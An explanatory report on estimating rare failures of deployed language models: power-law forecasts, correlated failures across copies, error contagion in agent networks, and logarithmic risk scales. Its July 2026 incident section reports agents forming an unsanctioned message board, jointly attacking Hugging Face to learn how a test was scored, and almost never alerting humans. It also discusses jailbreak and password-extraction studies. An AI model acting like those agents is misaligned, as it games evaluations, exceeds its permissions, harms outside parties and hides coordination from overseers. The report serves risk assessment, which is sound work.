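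Angell and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the hand-written target sentences used in the earlier work. Most of those earlier experiments did rely on such sentences, but the one with repeated sampling did not. Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the worst case among new queries, using 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They set aside 30% for evaluation and treated the rest as the deployment. The predictions were accurate, but the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, and because the split was random, rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts that span several orders of magnitude.

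Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, further reduce the number of samples needed by blending a model with a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure the rate of compliance with a harmful request in blends where compliance is common, then extrapolate to the original model. In their test, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and beat importance sampling. However, their importance sampling drew directly from the less safe version, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

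Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training. In one of their tasks, the model writes code to compare two secret values and fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. Neither version typically fails in 2,000 attempts, so a test of that size can't show whether the training helped. Their method exaggerates the difference between the versions until failures are common, then extrapolates back. It estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled answers, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

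These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given query, but not which queries people will send, so a developer still needs something like the fitted line to extrapolate from a test set to a deployment.

### Where the forecasts can fail

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the power law may largely reflect how the prompts in a dataset vary rather than how the model behaves in any particular situation. If so, a line fitted to one set of queries may not hold for another.

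Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to it described only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast was too low.

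The forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, so larger tests might produce better forecasts.

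Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a developer cannot avoid the problem just by checking that test queries resemble real traffic, because two distributions can be almost identical overall and still differ greatly in their extremes.

A forecast based on ten points also depends heavily on chance. If the riskiest query in the worked example had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the other points moved to stay on a straight line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%. With ten points and the usual estimates of S, random error tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why the line underestimated the risk in only 34% of the original cases. This upward bias is not a dependable safety margin, since a curved tail or a kind of query missing from the test can easily outweigh it.

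Predicting failures in a real deployment can also require more extrapolation than the original experiments tested. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, where each tenfold increase is an equal step, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

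The assumption of a fixed distribution is especially doubtful when there are adversaries. The forecasts apply to attackers who don't learn from the replies, but a real attacker can keep the queries that work and modify them. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. Some rewordings raised the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query 100 times, 11% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in their original wording, compared with 61% in their worst rewording. An attacker who deliberately searched for effective wordings would probably succeed more often.

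Developers could reduce some of these problems by repeating the forecast on live traffic, as Jones and colleagues propose. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would then serve as a warning before the first failure. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its riskiest queries follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible.

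Better forecasts of this kind would still cover only separate queries. The aggregate-risk formula treats the answers as independent once the queries are fixed. n is 1 million whether a million people each ask one question or a million agents each send one message to another agent. But one agent's faulty answer can become part of the next agent's query and change that query's elicitation probability. A tester could treat a whole run of interacting agents as a single query and check whether the run ends in harm, but n would then be the number of runs, and the tester would have to simulate each run with the full number of agents.

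## What changes when copies fail together

Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers in the model file) and often the same instructions, software and provider, so a single fault can hit many of them on the same day. Shared faults change how failures cluster, but not the expected number of failures. If each of N copies fails with probability p, that number is still Np, because expected values add even when failures are not independent.

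### Variance and the effective number of copies

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the failures of two copies go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a simple picture of it: with probability ρ all copies share one outcome, and otherwise each has its own. For two copies with the same failure rate:

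chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures much more likely. If each copy's daily chance of failure, p, is 1 in 10,000 and the correlation between copies, ρ, is 0.1, the chance that two given copies fail on the same day is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 million for independent copies. Once one copy has failed, any other copy has about a 10% chance of failing that day, a thousand times its usual rate.

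The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the daily number of failures fluctuates. Independent copies contribute p(1 − p) each. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies, so the total is:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For 10,000 copies with these values of p and ρ, the mean is one failure a day whether or not their failures are correlated. Correlation raises the variance from 1 to about 1,000. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from 1 to about 32.

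The same formula shows how many independent copies would fluctuate as much. The share of copies that fail has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, and for independent copies this would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of copies = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The 10,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. A million copies would also be equivalent to about 10, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

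An effective number of 10 means that averaging over all 10,000 copies smooths out failures no better than averaging over 10 independent copies would. The name is slightly misleading, because all 10,000 copies may still fail at once.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design systems with backup components have long dealt with common-cause failures, in which one fault or trigger makes many components fail at once. Their simplest model uses a beta factor, β, which is the share of each component's failures that have a common cause. If each component has a total failure probability of p, it fails with probability βp because of an event that disables the whole group, and with probability (1 − β)p independently of the others.

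With 10,000 copies, p of 1 in 10,000 per day and β of 0.1, the calculation is:

- Separate failures: 10,000 × 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.9 a day on average.
- Common-cause events: 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000 per day. Each disables 10,000 copies, which adds 0.1 failures a day on average.

The expected total is still one failure a day, but all copies now fail together about once in 270 years. If the copies were independent, the chance of all of them failing on a given day would be 1 in 10^40,000. Because each copy fails so rarely, β and ρ are almost equal, so the earlier figures for variance and effective number also apply here.

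An operator could easily miss the common cause. Ten years of records would have a 96% chance of containing no mass failure, and the operator would then see about 0.9 failures a day, slightly below the true average. Running more copies would not help, because 10,000 copies running for a day provide only one day's observation of an event that hits them all. By the rule of three, the operator would need 300,000 days without a mass failure, or more than 800 years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate of mass failures is no higher than 1 in 100,000 per day.

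The model also shows how much redundancy depends on failures being independent. If two aircraft systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. A beta factor of just 1% raises that chance to about 10⁻⁷, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

Since mass failures are too rare to count, engineers often estimate β from a checklist of what the components share. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a range of 0.5% to 5% from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits, they use 90%, which is an assumption. The gap between that figure and the IEC range shows how little anyone knows about the right value for AI.

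The assessor also has to decide which components belong to the same group. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and warns that uncertainty about the groups can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. AI copies belong to several overlapping groups. A faulty model update affects every copy of that version, while a data-centre outage affects only the copies running there, whichever model they belong to.

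Many common causes disable only some of the group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) includes the binomial failure rate model among the standard models of common-cause failure. In this model, each component has its own chance of surviving a shock. Suppose a shock hits the 10,000 copies on one day in 1,000 and disables each with a 10% chance, and that they never fail otherwise. The average is again one failure a day and ρ is again about 0.1, so the variance is also the same. Yet this deployment has no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and about 1,000 failures on the other. Knowing N, p and ρ is therefore not enough to tell an assessor how bad the worst day could be.

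### Any failure or mass failure

Correlation concentrates failures on fewer days, so it lowers the chance that a day has at least one failure. For the 10,000 copies, this chance is 63% if they are independent and 59% with a beta factor of 0.1. If they always failed together, it would be 0.01%, the same as for a single copy.

Whether correlation is harmful therefore depends on the outcome people fear. If every copy knows a trade secret, correlation reduces the risk of a leak, since 10,000 simultaneous leaks do no more damage than one. Assuming that copies fail independently overestimates the risk in this case. The same assumption underestimates the risk from prescription checkers, because pharmacists can cope when one checker fails, but probably not when every checker in the country fails on the same morning.

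### F-N curves

Safety engineers use F-N curves to distinguish risks that have the same average but a different spread. Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks, describes the curve as a plot of F, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. (Here N is a number of deaths, not of copies.) The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

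Suppose, for illustration, that each failure in the three deployments of 10,000 copies kills one person, and that all deaths on the same day count as one accident. Each deployment then causes an average of one death a day, but their F-N curves look very different:

| Deaths in one day | Independent failures | Beta factor of 0.1 | Partial shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 231 days a year | 217 days a year | Once in 2.7 years |
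| 10 or more | Once in 25,000 years | Once in 270 years | Once in 2.7 years |
| 500 or more | Practically never | Once in 270 years | Once in 2.7 years |
| All 10,000 | Practically never | Once in 270 years | Practically never |

The frequencies of one or more deaths, two or more, three or more, and so on add up to the expected number of deaths, which is the same for all three deployments. A score based on expected harm would therefore rate them equally.

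The public would probably not treat many deaths in one event as equivalent to the same number spread across separate events. The consultancy TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* observes that society tends to be more concerned about the single event, even if the risk to each individual is very small. Insurers have a similar reason to fear events that lead many customers to claim at once. Regulators can allow for this concern by drawing a limit on the graph and requiring the whole curve to stay below it.

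*Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, written for HSE, Britain's safety regulator, uses the curves to compare fatal accidents on railways with those in road and air transport. The curves can also show financial loss, which TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, mentions as another common measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests using F-N diagrams to display limits on the risk from advanced AI. The numbers for AI would be harder to obtain. Railways have decades of accident records, but the tail of an AI deployment's curve would depend largely on an assumed β.

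### Experiments on shared failures

The most direct measurements come from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). Two AI agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The researchers used ordinary program code, not another model, to check whether each agent had broken a hard requirement. They fixed their main hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the results.

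The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) or a model from Google (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each combination:

| Second agent | Both failed | Expected if independent | Correlation (ρ) | Second passed when first failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.92 | 8% |
| Same vendor, different model | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.75 | 3% |
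| Different vendor | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.82 | 13% |

When the same model filled both positions, at least one agent failed on 40% of missions, compared with the 62% expected if failures were independent. This correlation helps an operator who needs both agents to succeed, but it makes the second agent a poor backup.

Switching to a different model reduced the correlation, but switching vendors as well did not clearly reduce it further. The correlation was lower with the same vendor (0.75) than with a different one (0.82) because Ministral 8B failed on 51% of missions, and unequal failure rates limit how high the correlation can go. The difference disappears in a measure that corrects for this. The researchers tried only one alternative from each vendor, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

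In the sequence, the second agent received the first agent's output, so the first agent's failure may have caused some of these joint failures. But failures were also correlated in two other arrangements, where the agents could not see one another's work. In one of these, when at least one of two copies of Mistral Small failed a mission, both failed about 84% of the time, compared with 90% in the sequence.

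Even agents with nothing in common can fail together because some tasks are harder than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of the question from random variation. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, the errors of one model's repeated runs on the same question were almost uncorrelated around their average (−0.01 to 0.03). Different models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

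Deployed copies mostly receive different queries. If each copy draws its queries separately from the same fixed mix, the copies fail independently even though their weights are identical. Their failures become correlated when something changes for many of them at once, such as when doctors everywhere start prescribing a new drug that the model does not know, or when an effective attack spreads online. The 0.92 describes two agents working on the same task, so it is not a suitable value of ρ for a million copies doing unrelated work.

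In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. As in the F-N table, correlation made it more common for all of them to be right and for all of them to be wrong. All nine were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been right on about 29 items and almost certainly would not all have been wrong on any.

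*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar effective number, 2.6, for 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product labels. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with a low effective number can be useful, although Kohli's did no better than its best judge.

People also share mistakes, but apparently fewer of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three vendors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Replacing many human decision-makers with a few models could therefore make mistakes more correlated, even if each model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

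Choosing different brands may not be the best way to reduce correlated failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide in how 38 models write. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. The program saves more space when the answers share similar patterns. The researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled text to remove the part of the saving that came only from how often each character appeared.

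They then compared this distance with how often the 703 pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, a 48% drop. When they measured distance by the meaning of the answers instead, shared failure barely changed (0.141 to 0.139).

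After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure was a modest −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six the result could have been due to chance. Even the most dissimilar pairs of models shared more failures than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models is more reliable.

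### From task errors to dangerous failures

Most of these experiments measured mistakes that models make often, but the failures that matter most at scale may happen once in a million uses. A correlation between frequent mistakes may not hold for rare ones. That depends on what causes the correlation, and two simple ways of modeling the cause lead to very different results.

Suppose first that shared difficulty is the cause. Each copy's performance is the sum of a shared and a private component, both following a bell curve, and a copy fails when the sum falls below a cutoff. If the shared component accounts for 64% of the variance, the failures of two copies have a correlation of 0.44 when each fails 40% of the time. Moving the cutoff so that each fails once in 10,000 times reduces the correlation to about 0.065. In a beta-factor model with a constant β of 0.44, the correlation would stay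 about the same however rare the failures became. The two models are hard to tell apart in tests at high failure rates. Even in the bell-curve model, two copies that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together about 650 times as often as independent copies.

More data of the same kind may not resolve this. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that three agents can have the same failure rates and pairwise correlations in two cases, yet all succeed together 39% of the time in one and 33% in the other. When they fitted the bell-curve model to simulated data from the worse case, additional data narrowed the interval around the wrong value, so the supposed 95% lower limit on reliability was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions but only 1% with 2,000.

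A smaller experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives some evidence about less common failures. They placed Grok 4.5 before Mistral Small in 1,901 missions. Grok failed on only 1.7% of missions, but both agents failed on 33, about 17 times as many as independence would predict. The correlation works out at about 0.53. Some of the excess may come from errors in Grok's output, which Mistral Small received. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

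In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. They found that 3.66% of the answers complied with a malicious request. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 prompts. If the models had failed independently at the same rates, that number would have been about 1,370, or about 1,250 if all the harmful answers were to malicious prompts. All seven models failed on 18 prompts, compared with an expected zero if failures were independent.

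Harmful answers were correlated across models, but many prompts drew them from only some models. Of the 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful answer from only one model, and another 43 drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and no others. Using several model families would have contained many of these failures. The experiment cannot show how often copies of one model would fail together, because each model answered each prompt only once.

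Whether copies of one model fail together in a dangerous way depends mainly on whether the trigger can reach many of them. A rare mistake on an unusual query may stay isolated because few other copies receive that query, but attackers can send an effective jailbreak to every copy they can reach. A high β is therefore more plausible for jailbreaks, even if the model's ordinary errors are nearly independent across copies.

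## When copies affect one another

A million prescription checkers may all miss the same drug combination because they run the same model. Every copy has this defect from the start, and it would cause failures even if the copies never exchanged information. Copies can also cause one another to fail. If one writes a false allergy into a patient's shared record, other copies may read it and act on it when they would otherwise have worked correctly.

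Common-cause failures don't change the expected number of failures, Np, but failures that spread between copies increase it. If a developer measured p by testing copies in isolation, Np leaves out these extra failures and underestimates the expected total. Np is still an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, because one copy must fail on its own before failures can spread.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared a shared error with a local one. They arranged agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote, and had them answer questions that require facts from several documents. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on which of three Qwen models the agents ran. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by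 about 2 to 4 points. However, a large deployment has many more agents in which a local error can start.

### Pairs and links

N copies form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so multiplying the copies by ten multiplies the pairs by about a hundred. A thousand copies form about 500,000 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. If every pair had the same small chance of a harmful interaction, expected harm would grow with the square of N.

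Real networks use only some of these pairs. If each copy exchanges messages with ten others, there are 5N links, so the number of links grows only in proportion to N. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates a financial institution with 17 agents, which could form 136 pairs. When one important agent fails, the simulated system blocks the 6 agents that depend on it, directly or through others, and leaves the remaining 10 running. This illustrates that an assessor needs a map of the links as well as a count of the agents, but it is not evidence about how real failures spread, because the outcome follows from a programmed rule.

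### A branching model

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom each case infects. The same model works for copies if R is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes R others, these cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole cluster is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

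If each failure causes R others on average, the average cluster contains 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is above 1, the average has no limit, and one failure can start an outbreak that continues until it runs out of copies or somebody stops it. Many outbreaks still die out early by chance. If the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption when a failure has many small, independent chances of causing another, a single failure starts a large outbreak about 18% of the time when R is 1.1 and 80% of the time when it is 2.

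Now suppose that every copy is in contact with every other, and that a failed copy has a 0.001 chance of passing its failure to each of them. R is then 0.001 × (N − 1), so it rises as the operator adds copies. If each copy also fails on its own once in 1,000 days, the formula gives:

| Copies | R | Average cluster | Failures a day without spread | Failures a day with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
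| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

Nine times as many copies produce about 80 times as many failures. With 1,100 copies, R is about 1.1, so the formula no longer applies.

In a group this small, the change at R = 1 is less abrupt than the formula implies, because a copy that has already failed cannot fail again in the same outbreak. With this limit included, the average cluster has roughly 8 failures with 900 copies and roughly 50 with 1,100. A 22% increase in copies, less than a tenth of a step on a scale of powers of ten, therefore makes the average cluster about six times as large.

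A small pilot would give little warning of this. With 100 copies, nine in ten failures would stay isolated, and an assessor could reasonably conclude that the copies were almost independent. Scaling the pilot's failure rate up to 1,100 copies would predict 1.2 failures a day, while the model predicts an average of around 50.

### Where the model breaks down

The example depends on every copy being in contact with every other. If each copy has only ten contacts, R is 0.01 however many copies there are, and the total number of failures again grows in proportion to N. Adding copies is dangerous in this model only if it also gives existing copies more contacts.

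The average number of contacts can mislead too. Imagine 100 copies in a ring, each linked to two neighbours, and another 100 in which one central copy is linked to the other 99. Both networks average about two links per copy. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for errors to start growing from the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which measures how strongly the network can amplify a small disturbance. This eigenvalue is 2 for the ring and almost 10 for the centralised network, so the chance of an error passing along each link needs to be only about a fifth as high in the centralised network for the error to start growing.

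*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, adding contacts weakens every link and leaves R unchanged. R increases with the number of contacts only if each new link carries additional messages.

Detection and repair reduce R. In the model Niu and colleagues use, R depends on how many agents are unprotected, how likely an agent is to adopt an error it receives, and how much exposure a faulty agent causes before it is corrected. Halving the time to correction therefore halves R. In the example with 1,100 copies, intercepting one failure in ten before it spreads would bring R just below 1.

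An operator can also stop an outbreak by shutting down the copies, but only if it controls them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. It warns that some failures arise from interactions outside any single organisation's control. For instance, a company could contain a fault among its own purchasing agents but could not switch off the suppliers' agents that had already acted on it.

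### Network effects and destabilising dynamics

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks to change as AI agents take over roles from people. The networks may become larger because copies are cheap, faster because agents act quickly, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. In the branching model, greater density raises R, while greater speed leaves people less time to intervene. If the number of faulty copies doubles in every round of messages, a fault reaches 1,000 copies in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and others in which a malicious image spread this way through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

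Hammond and colleagues use the term "network effects" for consequences that depend on how a network's parts are connected. Errors can build up as information passes through the network. The links can also change, for example if agents come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, or if a developer's update accidentally connects a vast number of applications. A gradual change of this kind can cause a phase transition, a sudden shift in how the whole network behaves. Crossing R = 1 is a simple example. Hammond and colleagues are also concerned that many agents may run on a few similar models and so share the same faults.

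To illustrate how errors build up, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 used the latest version to answer ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, or a loss of about 6% per step if the losses were even. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so this rate is weak evidence about current models. The loss also depended on the length of the chain, not the number of copies. A million copies that each rewrote an original article once would lose far less per article than eight copies rewriting the same article in turn.

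The report treats "destabilising dynamics" as a separate risk factor. They arise when systems adapt to one another, so behaviour can change even if the number of copies and the links between them stay the same. The report lists feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions and distributional shift, in which conditions move away from those a system was designed for. The branching model cannot represent most of these because it assumes a fixed chance of passing on a failure. Even when N is 2, a pair of pricing agents can drive a price to an absurd level if each responds to the other's increases with a larger one.

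### Experiments on spreading errors

Xie and colleagues planted one error in groups of agents they built with six popular software frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, which they placed in the first agent's instructions. They counted the agents whose work relied on it. In five of the six frameworks the error reached every agent, and assigning some agents as reviewers did not reliably stop it.

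In two frameworks with a central coordinating agent, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other. The agents also did more work based on the error when the researchers intervened later, an average of 3.9 rounds by the sixth step compared with one round by the second.

These results look much worse than those of Yu and colleagues, who found that an error in one agent lowered accuracy by only a few points. The two experiments measured different things, since an agent can repeat a false statement without the group's final answer becoming wrong. Xie and colleagues also put the error in instructions the first agent was supposed to follow, which probably made it more persuasive than an ordinary mistake in another agent's message. It is still uncertain how far a typical error spreads.

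Niu and colleagues varied only the number of links between six copies of Grok 4.3, so that each could communicate with two, four or all five of the others. They gave the copies 36 fictional tasks, each with two possible answers. Each copy had its own correct source, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. One copy then passed on a false answer with a stated reliability of 80%.

| Links per copy | Neighbours that adopted the error, on average | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
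|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | one third |
| 4 | 1.33 | one third |
| 5 | 1.67 | one third |

The error spread further only because more copies were exposed to it, as the branching model would predict. But the experiment's design largely determined this result. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so only the two copies whose own source was rated below 80% reliable could adopt the error. The experiment confirms that the number of contacts matters, but it does not measure how easily language models mislead one another in ordinary work.

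It also shows that an R above 1 does not always lead to a runaway outbreak. With five links per copy, the first faulty copy caused 1.67 further failures on average. But on the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the error spread to an average of one third of the other copies and then stopped, because none of the rest would accept it. A high R in the first round is therefore less alarming if most copies are resistant and the susceptible ones soon run out.

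### Agents that correct one another

The links that carry errors can also carry corrections. If 17 agents each have an independent 65% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. An operator who cut every link to prevent contagion would lose this benefit.

Niu and colleagues calculate when a network can have both advantages. In their example with 32 agents, each agent needs at least 16 links to reach 90% accuracy by voting. If an agent that receives an error has a one-third chance of adopting it, R is 0.64 with 16 links and stays below 1 with up to 24. If the chance is two thirds, R is 1.28 with 16 links, so no network is both accurate enough and below the threshold. In that case, making agents less likely to accept what they receive would help more than redesigning the network.

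The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that this is doubtful for copies of one model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested a vote among three versions of an agent that identifies safety hazards. The vote protected against the weakest version but was not clearly better than the best one. Voting may still be worthwhile if the operator does not know which agent is best.

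Agents may also fail to check what they receive. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that a human colleague might question a dubious result, while a language-model agent typically accepts it and builds on it. The reviewer roles failed in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, which is consistent with this observation.

A dedicated check seems to work better. Xie and colleagues added a layer of software that splits each message into claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and, depending on its settings, either looks up uncertain claims or marks them as unverified. This kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the branching model, the layer lowers the chance that a message passes on a failure. However, all the agents share the layer, so a fault in it could affect every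 agent at once.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

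The test was designed with no links between agents, but the board made links easy to form. An agent had to find only that one place, and a single post there could reach every agent that read the board. Among 1,200 agents, there are about 719,000 possible pairs. An assessor who mapped only the links that a developer designed would have missed all the links the board created.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. Many more joined over the following days, partly because OpenAI started new batches of agents. Participation in the attack rose faster. Once one agent had confirmed a working method, the share of agents on the board taking part climbed from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

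Working together, the agents also reached several milestones in their efforts to cheat the test. METR judges that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached these alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task, because the results would be useful to the others. One agent coordinated much of this work, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that originated with it. Multiplying the number of agents by the chance that one would do the same alone would therefore have badly underestimated the risk.

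Interaction was only one cause. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which gave them a common reason to look for ways to cheat. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found interest in the scoring system in 97 of them and an assignment or division of labour in only 25. These agents seem to have shared a disposition to join, while the board gave them the opportunity and the means. The investigation cannot separate the effect of this disposition from that of the board, because nobody ran the same agents without a board.

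The incident also offers some evidence on whether agents restrain one another. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a real person to request access to data, another vetoed it and the first agent complied. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

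The attack faded after a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, so the records cannot show how far participation would have spread otherwise. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expects that it missed some of their errors, so its finer classifications are less certain than the overall numbers.

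## What a logarithmic scale does to large differences in number

One model may run as a single copy and another as a billion. To fit both on one chart, an assessor can use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step stands for multiplication by the same factor. If that factor is ten, the score for N copies is log₁₀ N, the power of ten that equals N:

| Copies (N) | log₁₀ N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
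| 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 million | 6 |
| 1 billion | 9 |

Numbers in between get decimals, so two million copies score 6.30. Doubling the number of copies adds 0.30 wherever the doubling starts.

### Why assessors use logarithms

Logarithms suit quantities that people know only roughly. Epoch AI's estimate of how many human workers GPT-5 could match ran from 400,000 to 300 million, or 5.6 to 8.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. On an ordinary chart, the lower end of that range would be almost indistinguishable from zero. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) also used a logarithm to compare possible asteroid collisions, because its measure of risk ranged from below 10⁻¹¹ to above 10⁻¹.

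Logarithms also turn products into sums. If a million copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, and each failure costs $1,000, the base-10 logarithm of the expected loss is 6 − 4 + 3 = 5, so the expected loss is $100,000. Errors add too. If each of the three inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by up to three steps, a factor of 1,000.

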